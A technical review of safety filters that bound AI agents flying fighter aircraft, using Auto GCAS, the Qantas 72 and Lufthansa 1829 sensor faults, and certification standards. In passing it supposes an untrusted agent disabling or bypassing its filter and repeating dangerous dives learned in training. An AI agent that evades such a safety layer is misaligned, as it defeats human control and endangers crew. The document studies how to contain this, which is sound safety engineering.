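AI agents have also begun to fly F-16s that are closer to the standard aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was controlling an F-16 from VENOM, a joint programme with the Air Force. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can flip a switch to change between human and AI control. The modification left the jet's core software unchanged, so the F-16's existing limits on load factor and angle of attack presumably still apply. DARPA does not mention a separate safety filter. It plans to fly several of these aircraft together,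 so any filter would have to keep them apart as well as within their own limits.

Saab and the German company Helsing flew an AI agent called Centaur on a Gripen E in 2025. The Gripen E keeps its flight-critical software separate from its tactical software, so engineers can add an agent without rewriting the flight controller. Accounts differ on whether Centaur controlled the aircraft directly or a pilot carried out its commands. This matters for safety because a pilot who carries out each command can refuse a dangerous one, as a safety filter would.

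### Putting the parts together

| Flights | Source of commands | Protection | Use of MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-33, 2004 | MPC following a route | Hard limits on commands, pilot on board | Guidance |
| Small drone | MPC following a path | Hard limits on commands, soft limits on airspeed and angle of attack | Guidance |
| X-62A, 2024 | Human pilot | Guardrails | None |
| X-62A, 2022 and 2026 | AI agents | Safety pilot; safety trip described in 2022 | None reported |
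| VENOM F-16, 2026 | AI agent | Pilot with a switch, existing flight software | None reported |

None of these flights passed an AI agent's commands through an MPC safety filter with a verified solver, but the separate tests make the combination look practical. The solver on the small drone handled nine state variables and 150 planned inputs ten times a second. A 40-step filter based on the X-62A model would have eight state variables and 80 planned inputs. The filter would also have to meet hard limits and end every plan in a terminal set, which may take more than one iteration per update. A solver with a proven time limit would be slower still.

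An MPC filter could replace Guardrails on the X-62A without engineers having to rebuild the chain of commands, since it could use the same inputs and outputs. The flights could keep a safety pilot and the same high minimum altitude. A human could first try to exceed the limits, as in 2024, and an AI agent could take over once the filter had passed those tests.

Such flights should also test the escape, which ordinary flying may never use. The test team could stop the solver at a chosen moment and let the aircraft fly its stored plan to the end. They could then compare the predicted path with the actual one to measure the error that the filter's safety margin has to cover. They could repeat the test at different speeds, weights and heights, sometimes with the wrong weight in the filter's model.

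## What automatic protection has done in service

Software that overrides the pilot has flown on fighters and airliners for decades, so its record covers far more flying than any test programme. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reports in *In-flight upset* (2011) that the Airbus A330 and A340 alone had flown over 28 million hours by the end of 2009, whereas the Guardrails tests on the X-62A took five flights.

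These older systems depend on sensors in the same way as an MPC filter, and they show what happens when software with authority over an aircraft receives false data. They cannot show how well an MPC filter would control an AI agent, because most of them do not use MPC and the commander was human.

### A pull-up at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) prevents an F-16 from flying into the ground. It repeatedly predicts the path of one prepared recovery, a roll to wings level and a pull-up of about 5 g, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the recovery would only just clear the ground, the system flies it. Auto GCAS therefore uses the backup manoeuvre approach and does not search for other recoveries.

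Hobbs and colleagues describe how Auto GCAS saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The student lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor called three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

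The system has to act late because fighter pilots often dive at the ground on purpose, and until the last moment a normal attack looks much like a fatal one. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the system's first save was in a steep strafing attack, where the pilot dives to fire at a target on the ground. The student's dive averaged more than 900 feet per second, so acting one second earlier would have meant acting about 900 feet higher, where a conscious pilot might still have been aiming.

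Such unwanted interventions, called nuisance activations, could lead pilots to switch the system off. The developers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. By the time the system acts, a pilot who intended to pull up would normally have done so. According to Defence Blog, the pilot can also override the system.

*Auto GCAS*, from the F-16's manufacturer Lockheed Martin, gives the highest count of F-16 saves, at 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The official count in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* is 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, but this count is probably older. The laboratory also attributes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying controllable aircraft into the ground, and says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these. The 98 per cent figure presumably comes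 from analysing earlier crashes, because a dozen saves are too few to establish it so precisely.

In two saves over Nevada that Popular Science describes, Auto GCAS acted at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground, and the unconscious pilots woke during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery. An AI agent that dived because of a flaw in its training might instead request the same dive again as soon as it regained control, so the safety layer would have to keep intervening or hand the aircraft to another controller.

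### Two false readings 1.2 seconds apart

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an A330 with 315 people on board, was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet. One of its three air data units, which process measurements such as airspeed and angle of attack, began sending brief false values. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received contradictory stall and overspeed warnings. Two minutes later, the flight computers pushed the nose down.

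The aircraft reached 8.4 degrees nose-down and lost 690 feet in 23 seconds. For about two seconds it did not respond to the captain's stick. The recorded vertical load fell to −0.8 g, which threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. Less than three minutes later, the aircraft lost another 400 feet in a second, weaker pitch-down. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew diverted to Learmonth and landed safely.

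The computers had a check that should have removed the false values. They normally used the average of the first two angle-of-attack readings, and compared all three 25 times a second:

1. If the first or second reading differed too much from the middle one, the computers ignored the new readings and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
2. If the difference lasted more than one second, they rejected that air data unit for the rest of the flight.
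3. Otherwise, when the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted the next average without checking it against the third reading.

On Flight 72, one false reading started the 1.2-second wait and disappeared before the computers could reject the unit. Another was present just as the wait ended. Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulation with a true angle of attack of 2.3 degrees and a false reading of 50.6, which average about 26 degrees. The computers responded with 10 degrees of nose-down elevator, 4 from the stall protection and 6 from a function that counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed.

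The middle of the three readings would have been close to 2.3 degrees. Airbus had not used the middle reading because the second and third sensors sit close together on the right of the fuselage. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both can be wrong in the same direction, which makes the middle reading wrong too. Under Airbus's design, an average above 30 degrees would have switched the stall protection off, so a false reading of 58 degrees would have done less harm than one of 50.6.

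Airbus had introduced the flaw before the A330 entered service, while correcting a different problem found in flight tests. After the accident, Airbus first told crews to switch off a faulty air data unit. When the same fault occurred on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew switched the unit off within 28 seconds and the aircraft did not pitch down. Airbus then removed the 1.2-second wait and added checks for readings that oscillate. Investigators never found out exactly why the air data unit failed, though it probably attached the value of one measurement to the label of another.

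### Two sensors frozen at the same angle

Lufthansa Flight 1829, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board, left Bilbao on 5 November 2014. An interim report by the German accident investigators, BFU (2015), describes the sequence of events.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:48 | The aircraft takes off |
| 07:56–07:57 | Two of the three angle-of-attack sensors freeze at about 4.5 degrees |
| 08:03:52 | The co-pilot disconnects the autopilot, and the stall protection lowers the nose |
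| 08:04:54 | The flight computers reject the third sensor, the only one still working |
| 08:05:20 | The aircraft is level again, with the stick held two-thirds back |
| 08:36 | The crew switches off the third sensor's air data unit, sees no change and switches it on again |
| 08:59 | The crew switches off the second unit, which ends the stall protection |
| 09:49 | The aircraft lands safely |

The readings, frozen at 4.5 degrees, caused no trouble at first because that was a safe angle. But a wing stalls at a smaller angle as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound, so the computers lower the protection's threshold as speed rises. At 67.5 per cent of the speed of sound, the threshold was 4.2 degrees, below the frozen reading, so the computers treated the aircraft as too close to a stall and lowered the nose.

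Lowering the nose reduced the real angle of attack but could not change the frozen readings. The descent reached 4,000 feet per minute, and the aircraft fell from about 31,000 to 27,000 feet before the captain stopped it by pulling the stick fully back. Nobody was injured. The pilots then had to keep pulling for almost an hour, until technicians on the ground, communicating by text message, helped them find the cause.

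*Airworthiness Directive 2015-0135R3* (2018), from the European aviation regulator EASA, warns that in the worst case pilots cannot stop the nose from dropping even with the stick pulled fully back. Within five weeks of the incident, Airbus and EASA introduced an emergency procedure that told crews to switch off two air data units. Airlines later had to replace the captain's and first officer's sensors with a type less prone to blockage.

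Airbus also improved the software. The U.S. Department of Transportation describes a version designed to detect several blocked sensors at once. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2019) required a further upgrade on about 1,250 US aircraft. It kept a 36-month deadline for the A320, although a pilots' union had asked for 24 months.

### A correct filter with a false state

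An MPC filter could make the same mistakes without any error in its solver or its proof. The proof assumes that every plan starts from the aircraft's real state. If a sensor reports an angle of attack of 26 degrees when the true angle is 2.3, the filter plans as if the aircraft had stalled. No plan can meet a hard limit that the aircraft already appears to exceed. A filter with soft limits would look for the plan that reduces the apparent breach fastest, which would push the nose down hard.

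Repeating the calculation helps only if the false reading goes away. After a short spike, the next measurement gives the filter the true state again. With a frozen sensor, every new plan starts from the same false angle, so the filter keeps commanding the nose down. The altitude floor offers some protection, because every plan must also stay above it. But if the filter's model includes the loss of lift in a stall, a false stall reading may make a normal pull-up look impossible.

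A falsely low reading can be just as dangerous. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an A320 that crashed near Perpignan in 2008 after water froze inside two of its angle-of-attack sensors. The crew slowed the aircraft to test its stall protection, but the frozen sensors kept the protection from activating, and all seven people on board died.

### More sensors, of different kinds

With three sensors, the computers can identify one that is wrong, provided the other two are right. Suppose each sensor freezes on one flight in 10,000. If the failures are independent, two sensors will freeze together on about three flights in 100 million. If the ice that freezes one sensor also freezes another in 1% of cases, two will freeze together about a hundred times as often, on about three flights in a million.

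Dissimilar sensors are less likely to fail together, but their readings also differ more in normal flight, so the computers must tolerate larger disagreements. Changing the make of only one of the three sensors does not help much. After the Lufthansa incident, EASA allowed a different make in the standby position, but the captain's and first officer's sensors were still the same make. If both froze, they could still outnumber the third. The new sensors are less likely to freeze, but the software still has to detect it when they do.

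Good sensors do not help if a computer corrupts their data. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 pitched down for four or five seconds before its autopilot corrected the motion. The French investigators' notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, reports that the pitch-down probably happened during a switch between flight computers. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports that the aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries. Airbus warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data and that about 6,000 aircraft might need a fix, according to Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025).

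Separate computers can catch such errors by comparing results. Each main flight computer on the A330 has two channels that do the same calculation with software from different teams. But both teams worked from the same specification, which mishandled two false readings 1.2 seconds apart, so comparing the channels' results could not reveal the flaw.

### Checks against the aircraft's motion

A computer can also check the angle of attack without another angle-of-attack sensor. In still air with the wings level, the angle is roughly

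$$\alpha\approx\theta-\gamma,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle of the nose above the horizon and $\gamma$ is the angle of the flight path. When the Lufthansa captain took over, the nose was 3.5 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft was descending at about 4,000 feet per minute. At roughly 215 metres per second, its path was about 5.4 degrees below the horizon. The true angle of attack was therefore near 2 degrees, while the frozen sensors still gave 4.5. The ATSB lists a comparison between pitch and angle of attack among the features that could have prevented or reduced the Qantas problem.

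MPC already predicts the aircraft's next state, so it can also easily check a sensor by comparing the reading with the prediction. If the filter lowers the nose and predicts that the angle of attack will fall by 2 degrees, but the reading doesn't change, something is wrong. The fault may be in the model rather than the sensor, for example because ice has changed the wing. The check is also of little use in steady flight, when even a working sensor's reading hardly changes.

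Every check needs a threshold and a waiting time. A tight threshold may reject a good sensor in a gust, while a loose one lets larger errors through. A long wait ignores short spikes but delays the response to a real stall. Added checks also create new situations for engineers to analyse. The Qantas flaw was in the software's return to normal operation after its special handling of bad data, so tests of an MPC filter should include every such change.

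### Allowing for errors in the measured state

The filter can assume that each measurement may be wrong by a known amount, and widen its robust margins to match. In the earlier dive, an aircraft sinking at 50 metres per second needed 62.5 metres to level out at 20 m/s². If the sink rate could be wrong by 5 metres per second and the height by 10 metres, the filter must allow for

$$\frac{(50+5)^2}{2\times20}+10\approx 86\text{ metres}.$$

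Allowing for sensor error helps protect an aircraft that is in more danger than its sensors indicate. It does not prevent false interventions, and may cause more of them. If the Lufthansa protection had allowed for an error of 1 degree, it would have treated the frozen reading of 4.5 degrees as a possible 5.5 and become ready to act at a lower speed, earlier in the climb. No useful margin could have covered the false reading on Qantas 72, which was 48 degrees too high. Error margins are suited to ordinary noise, but separate checks have to exclude faulty sensors.

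When the checks do not show which sensor is right, the filter could look for an input that is safe for every plausible state. At 31,000 feet, a gentle descent would have been safe whether the Lufthansa aircraft's angle of attack was 2 degrees or 4.5. Close to the ground, there may be no such input, because the nose must go down if the stall is real and stay up if it is false.

### Limits on the filter's authority

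Designers can reduce the harm from a false state by restricting what the filter may command. The A330's stall protection and pitch-up compensation could together move the elevator by only about 10 degrees. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only if the high reading lasted at least two seconds, and the pitch-up compensation did not work at approach speeds. When Airbus simulated the same fault just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even with no response from the pilots. The ATSB concluded that the flaw was very unlikely to have caused a worse accident than the one on Flight 72.

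An MPC filter could have similar restrictions. For example, it might never command less than 0.5 g based on angle-of-attack data alone, which would keep people in their seats. But limiting the filter's authority also makes it less effective when the danger is real. If the filter in the dive could command only 2 g instead of about 3, levelling out would take 128 metres of altitude instead of 62.5. The filter would have to step in earlier, and might not be able to save an aircraft that started lower.

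A time limit has similar drawbacks. A two-second wait would have blocked the false readings on Qantas 72, each of which lasted less than a second, but not the frozen ones on Lufthansa 1829. In a real dive, the same wait would use up height needed for the recovery.

An override is the strongest limit on authority, and it is the limit for which an AI commander makes the biggest difference. Both airliner crews resisted the false commands, and the Lufthansa crew eventually switched the protection off. An untrusted AI agent cannot have an override, because it could then disable the filter whenever the filter interfered with its commands. A remote operator could have one, but may respond too slowly or lose the radio link.

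A better design might switch to a simple controller that does not use the doubtful sensors. The Lufthansa pilots checked their airspeed against a table of expected speeds for given nose angles and engine settings. A backup controller could use such a table to hold the wings level at a safe nose angle and thrust while the computers or a remote operator identified the fault. But the system would first have to detect that the data were doubtful, and flying straight ahead would not avoid a mountain in the aircraft's path.

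### How much a service record can prove

The A330 and A340 had one false intervention of the Qantas kind in 28 million flight hours, or about 0.36 per ten million hours. The ATSB notes that this met the guideline for a hazardous failure, which allows at most one per ten million hours. With only one event, though, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 2 per ten million hours, so the true rate could have been twice the guideline.

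Almost no service record is long enough to show how often rarer failures occur. Hobbs and colleagues give the standard for the most serious failures in commercial aviation as one in a billion flight hours. A fleet would have to fly about three billion hours without such a failure to support that rate with 95 per cent confidence, which is over 100 times the A330 and A340 total. Engineers therefore have to combine flying experience with hazard analysis. Changing the software also makes past flying weaker evidence about future flying, because those hours were flown with the old version.

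The Auto GCAS record is harder to interpret because the published counts include saves but not failures or unnecessary activations. The saves are strong evidence that the system is worth having, but they provide little evidence of how often it would fail. Even if it had worked all 12 times an F-16 needed it, a failure rate of up to 22 per cent per emergency would be consistent with that result at 95 per cent confidence.

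Many relevant events never reach the public record. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* describes how automatic protection saved an F-22 over Alaska in 2020, an event the US Air Force disclosed only later. On airliners, protection may correct a mistake with only a brief change in pitch to report. The investigation of an Air France A321 in 2012, *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection*, covers one such case, which left the aircraft undamaged.

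Warning signs can also go unrecognised. The air data unit that failed on Qantas 72 had sent similar false values on the same aircraft in September 2006. Those values caused stall warnings but did not affect the flight path. Maintenance staff found no fault and returned the aircraft to service. Two years before the Lufthansa incident, EASA (2012) reported in a directive that an A330's angle-of-attack sensors had all become blocked during a climb, which set off the stall protection. The directive dealt with the plates around the sensors, which EASA suspected of contributing to the blockage.

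The record of sensor faults is useful for any aircraft with similar sensors, because ice blocks a sensor whether a human or an AI agent is flying. The record of saves depends much more on who or what is flying. Auto GCAS mostly rescues pilots who are unconscious, disoriented or distracted, whereas an agent may repeatedly fly close to the ground because doing so helped it win in training. Designers could measure this difference by recording every MPC filter intervention, along with the agent's request, the raw sensor readings and the rejected plans.

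## Building the case for certification

Before an authority approves an aircraft, it needs to see how the proofs, code checks, simulations and flight tests together show that the aircraft is safe enough. In civil aviation, engineers first list the aircraft's functions and work out what could happen if each one failed or misbehaved. They grade each outcome, from catastrophic down to no effect on safety. The grade sets a development assurance level from A, the strictest, to E. Engineers then write safety requirements, assign them to components and collect evidence that each component meets its requirements.

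One hazard for an aircraft commanded by an AI agent is an unrecoverable descent. The matching safety requirement is that the aircraft stays above its height floor whatever the agent requests. The filter, the sensors and the flight controller must each meet part of that requirement.

An assurance argument records why the evidence is sufficient. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, use two lines of logic to show how a safety filter changes the argument:

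$$C\wedge V\ \therefore\ P\qquad\text{becomes}\qquad C'\wedge R\wedge V'\ \therefore\ P.$$

Here $C$, $V$ and $R$ are the properties that engineers must verify for the controller, the vehicle and the filter, and $P$ is the safety of the aircraft. $C'$ and $V'$ should be easier to verify than $C$ and $V$, because the filter helps keep the aircraft safe. The sign $\therefore$ means "therefore" in the inductive sense, so the evidence makes the conclusion credible but does not prove it.

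### An argument for the height floor

Suppose the main claim is that no AI request can take the aircraft below its height floor. Seven smaller claims support it.

| | Claim | Evidence | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requests reach the flight controller only through the filter | Analysis of every data path | A test mode bypasses the filter |
| 2 | A safe plan exists when the agent takes control | A check at switch-on | Someone enters the wrong floor |
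| 3 | The filter sends only inputs from plans that passed its check | Code proof, tests on the flight computer | A fault corrupts the filter's memory |
| 4 | If no new plan passes in time, the filter flies the stored one | Timing analysis, tests that stop the solver | One fault stops the solver and the fallback |
| 5 | The measured state is close enough to the true state | Several sensors, comparison with predicted motion | Sensors freeze together |
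| 6 | The aircraft responds as the model predicts, within a stated error | Flight tests and simulation | Ice or extra weight weakens the pull-up |
| 7 | For any errors that small, a plan that passes keeps the aircraft above the floor and leaves another safe plan | Mathematical proof | The proof omits something, such as fuel |

The aircraft starts with a safe plan (claim 2), always has another (claim 7), and flies only safe plans (claims 3 and 4). Claims 5 and 6 connect the mathematics to the real aircraft, and claim 1 rules out any way to bypass the filter.

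Claim 6 is the weakest part of the case. Computers can compare sensors throughout a flight, but an error in the model may not show until an escape begins, as in the earlier dive. Test flights provide only limited evidence. If a team flies 59 escapes and all of them stay within the stated error, it can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of similar escapes would exceed it. To lower that limit from 5 per cent to one in a million, the team would have to fly about three million such escapes.

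Engineers therefore need a physical explanation of why the error stays small, based on measured lift, known weight and fault-free control surfaces. They can also limit the main claim to the weights, speeds and altitudes they have tested, in ice-free air. The agent would then have to hand over control before the aircraft left those conditions.

### A neural-network wingman

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) examines a hypothetical flight test, Have Leash, for hazards. In the test, a neural network would fly a wingman into formation with a crewed lead aircraft, and a barrier-function filter would keep the wingman clear of the lead and inside a geofence. The wingman would be the X-62A or a Learjet, with a safety pilot on board and an automatic safety trip.

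Their method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, can find accidents in which every component works as designed. It has four steps:

1. List the losses to avoid and the hazards that could cause them. The team listed five losses, such as injury and damage to the aircraft, and six hazards, such as flying too close to another aircraft.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back.
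3. For each signal in the diagram, work out whether it would be dangerous if it were missing, wrong for the situation, early, late, or too long or short.
4. Write a requirement that prevents each dangerous case.

For example, the lead's position reports might stop while the wingman is close by. The filter cannot keep the wingman at a safe distance from an aircraft it cannot locate, so the wingman must alert the lead's pilot and follow a contingency plan.

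The analysis also showed that if the crew changes a geofence in flight, the new fence might leave the wingman too close to turn away in time. The team therefore required the crew's interface to check the wingman's distance from the new fence before passing the change to the filter. An MPC filter needs the same check, because its proof assumes that a safe plan exists at the start.

The filter must correct any command that would break the separation limit or take the aircraft out of the approved airspace. Its corrections must stay within the limits of the airframe and the pilot, and it must act only when necessary. If it fails, it must send an error signal that hands control to the safety pilot.

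Hobbs and colleagues left for later design work how often the filter may miss a dangerous command or change a safe one, how often it must run, and how much noise and delay it must tolerate. They had not written the contingency plans either. Some safety rules were outside the filter's task. For example, only the network's training and the safety pilot would enforce the rule that the wingman should stay out of the lead's jet wash.

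The assumptions also make the problem easier. The test would take place in daylight and clear weather, away from other traffic and high enough to rule out hitting the ground. Where a requirement relies on the safety pilot, an uncrewed aircraft would need a substitute, such as a stored plan or a simple backup controller.

Because of a copying error, the published requirements call for the lead to report an invalid "orientation rate" when it finds an unreasonable fuel reading. A program could meet that requirement and still send the wrong warning, so people must review the requirements.

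### A filter that the military handbook did not foresee

MIL-HDBK-516C lists the criteria by which the US military judges whether an aircraft is airworthy. The handbook assumes that engineers can verify a controller directly. Rowanhill and colleagues examined how a neural network with an optimising filter could meet the criteria in sections 14 and 15, which cover system safety and software. Their filter used barrier functions, not MPC.

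They checked whether the handbook's usual verification method would work for each relevant criterion and found only two that needed an assurance argument instead. Criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan for verifying every function, and they concluded that the argument could meet it in full. Criterion 14.3.3 requires engineers to evaluate whether the software contributes to hazards. The argument meets it only in part, because it covers only the hazards that the filter's limits prevent.

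The main claim in the case for certification is that the filter's output keeps the aircraft within its limits even when the network's command is unsafe. It depends on the claims that every command passes through the filter, that a reliable algorithm can run the filter fast enough, and that engineers have derived the barrier functions correctly. The filter must also be able to satisfy all the barrier functions at once. For example, a climb that keeps the aircraft above the height floor must not exceed the load-factor limit.

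The argument requires 51 pieces of evidence, according to the paper, although the paper's breakdown by type adds up to 55. Eleven are proofs or other mathematical analysis, and many others concern simulations and the models behind them. Only one is an analysis of how much computation is needed. An MPC filter would need much more evidence of this kind, since it may have to solve for 80 numbers at each step instead of two. The argument for an MPC filter would also replace the barrier functions with a terminal set, a proof of recursive feasibility and a check on each plan.

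The study designed an argument but did not collect the evidence for a real aircraft. Its definition of a safe command assumes that the aircraft carries out the command correctly, so the argument does not cover a jammed elevator. The team ran out of time to analyse sections 4 and 6, which deal with systems and control behaviour. Those sections may well contain harder criteria for a filter that changes how the aircraft responds.

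### Counting the work for an electric aircraft

*Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020), a study funded jointly by NASA and the FAA, examines whether run-time assurance reduces the work of certification. It compares two plans for the flight controls of a notional electric vertical-takeoff aircraft, one using conventional methods and one using run-time assurance, by counting the activities in each.

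The function studied was automatic landing. In the run-time assurance version, an advanced controller with a low assurance level normally lands the aircraft. When the aircraft's state gets close to a safety boundary, a monitor with a high assurance level switches to a simpler controller, which also has a high assurance level. The simpler controller leaves more of the flying to the pilot, so the plan assumes the pilot is highly trained.

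| | Conventional | Run-time assurance |
|---|---|---|
| System activities | 110 | 110 |
| Software activities, light-aeroplane rules | 880 | 848 |
| Software activities, stricter rules | 1,024 | 983 |

The saving in software activities is only about 4 per cent, but Peterson and colleagues expect the main benefit to come from updates. When developers change the advanced controller, they don't have to verify the monitor again. In one scenario, this cut the number of activities by a factor of up to seven.

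These counts ignore how long each activity takes. The researchers realised during the work that defining the safety boundaries would take substantial effort, and they recommended a further study to measure it. They also left open how engineers could show that the boundaries, the most important part of the design, are right for the aircraft. An MPC filter computes its boundary in flight, but engineers would also need a way to validate its model and terminal set.

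### Solver code under DO-178C

Authorities generally accept DO-178C as the standard for airborne software. It has 71 objectives at level A and 62 at level C. At level A, engineers must trace each requirement through the design to the code and the tests, and trace all the code back to a requirement. Their tests must run every statement and show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The engineers must also analyse the software's longest running time, memory use and arithmetic errors.

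Satisfying modified condition/decision coverage gives little assurance that an optimisation solver will work in flight. Suppose the solver's main loop continues while the error is too large and the iteration count is below 500. Three tests cover that decision: one where the loop continues, one where it stops because the error is small enough, and one where it stops because the count has reached 500. These tests do not show whether the solver will reach 500 iterations during a real dive, or whether its plan will be safe if it does.

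Testers also need to know what output is correct. This is obvious for a rule such as "limit the load factor to 4 g". For a plan with 80 inputs, they must compare the plan with another solver's answer or check that it meets the mathematical conditions for the best plan. Off-the-shelf solvers also contain code for problems that the aircraft never has to solve. Engineers must remove that code or show that it cannot run by accident.

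DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, allows mathematical proof to replace some of the reviews and tests. Proof suits a solver better than testing does, since a proof can cover every starting state. The proof method must be sound, meaning it never proves a false property, and engineers must justify every assumption. They must also show that the compiled program keeps the properties proved for the source code, and still run some tests on the real processor. The code proof by Cohen and colleagues for the ellipsoid method is evidence of this kind, but it assumes exact arithmetic, which engineers would still have to justify.

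A simpler approach is to apply the strictest level to the program that checks each plan, because its requirement is easy to trace and test. A solver isolated from that program might then need only a lower level.

### What ASTM F3269 requires

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) describes run-time assurance for functions that developers have not assured by aviation methods. The standard applies mainly to uncrewed aircraft. Its design has four trusted parts: an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor that watches for dangerous behaviour, a recovery function that supplies safe commands, and a switch that selects which commands the aircraft receives.

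The standard limits where designers may use the system. If $D_R$ is the set of conditions in which a recovery function works, and $D_M$ the set in which the monitor can detect trouble, the system covers only

$$D_{\text{RTA}}=D_R\cap D_M.$$

A monitor that detects a dive at any speed gives no protection at speeds too low for the recovery pull-up. For an MPC filter, $D_R$ contains the states from which a safe plan exists and for which engineers have validated the model.

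Designers must account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery, and must detect failures of the trusted parts. ASTM recommends setting an acceptable rate of false alarms and preventing rapid switching back and forth. It also advises against using run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed function.

A predictive safety filter does not quite fit this design. The standard requires the switch to select exactly one source, either the untrusted function or a recovery function, whereas the filter may send a command between the two. Designers could treat the whole filter as a recovery function that is always selected. But a recovery function must accept only trusted data, so the agent's request would first have to pass through the input manager. That seems workable, because the request affects only which safe plan the filter chooses. The standard also allows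 additional components for designs that do not match its pattern.

### Rules still in draft

In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to each area of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released draft technical guidance for comment, covering reinforcement learning and operations with no human present. EASA's rules do not cover military aircraft, but they may influence the evidence that military authorities expect.

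The FAA's published roadmap for assuring AI distinguishes AI trained before use from AI that keeps learning in operation, which needs extra monitoring, according to *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026). This review calls the available guidance fragmented and exploratory. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US report from June 2026, also describes uncertainty about how to certify AI functions confidently.

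The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025, they expected to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate paper on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027, so developers of fighter agents will probably have to wait longer for guidance that fits their methods.

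### Does a certified filter allow a less assured AI?

Supporters of run-time assurance argue that the AI needs little assurance of its own if a trusted layer bounds its behaviour. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that the learned part may contain surprises, as long as the architecture stops them from affecting safety. ASTM presents run-time assurance as a way to use functions that have no DO-178 evidence. In the designs that Peterson and colleagues describe, the untrusted controller may have a low assurance level or none.

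Fenn and colleagues disagree, arguing that under current processes the AI still needs at least level C if the protective layer needs level A. DO-178C has 62 objectives at level C, only nine fewer than at level A, and a neural network has no lines of code that engineers can trace to requirements. Designers may also take credit for the protection only once, so if they have already lowered the AI's level because a pilot can take over, they cannot lower it again because of the filter. An MPC design that also lowers its solver's level might face the same objection.

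Fenn and colleagues add that the protective layer must detect every failure of the AI in all operating conditions, and doubt that this is feasible. For hazards covered by its limits, a predictive safety filter has an easier task, because it checks where each command would take the aircraft and does not have to recognise that the agent has failed.

The more often the filter has to intervene, the more reliable each intervention must be. Suppose it fails once in a million interventions. If a careful pilot needs it once in 1,000 hours, it fails once in a billion hours. If an agent needs it ten times an hour, it fails once in 100,000 hours. Designers could disconnect an agent that triggers too many interventions, but a fighter agent may have good reason to fly at its limits for much of a fight. Designers should therefore hold the filter to the same standard as a flight controller, which works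 continuously, and assume that the agent always makes the worst possible request. If the filter meets the full safety target on that assumption, the agent's quality no longer matters for the hazards the filter covers.

That conclusion holds only if no single fault can defeat both the agent and the filter. They may share sensors, power supplies, data-processing software, or errors about how the aircraft flies. For example, an agent trained in a simulator that overstates how sharply the aircraft can pull up may learn to dive too low, and a filter whose model has the same error will allow the dive, where a human pilot might have left more room. Designers can reduce this risk by basing the filter's model on flight tests instead of the agent's simulator, and by giving the filter its own sensors.

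The filter can justify a lower assurance level for the AI only for hazards that the filter's limits cover. Over an empty test range, a filter that enforces the floor and the geofence may cover every catastrophic outcome, in which case a lower level for the AI is reasonable. If the same aircraft flies in shared airspace and its filter does not account for other traffic, a mid-air collision is still possible. Designers would have to add traffic to the filter's limits, provide another trusted system to avoid collisions, or assure the AI itself to level A for that task, which nobody yet knows how to do.
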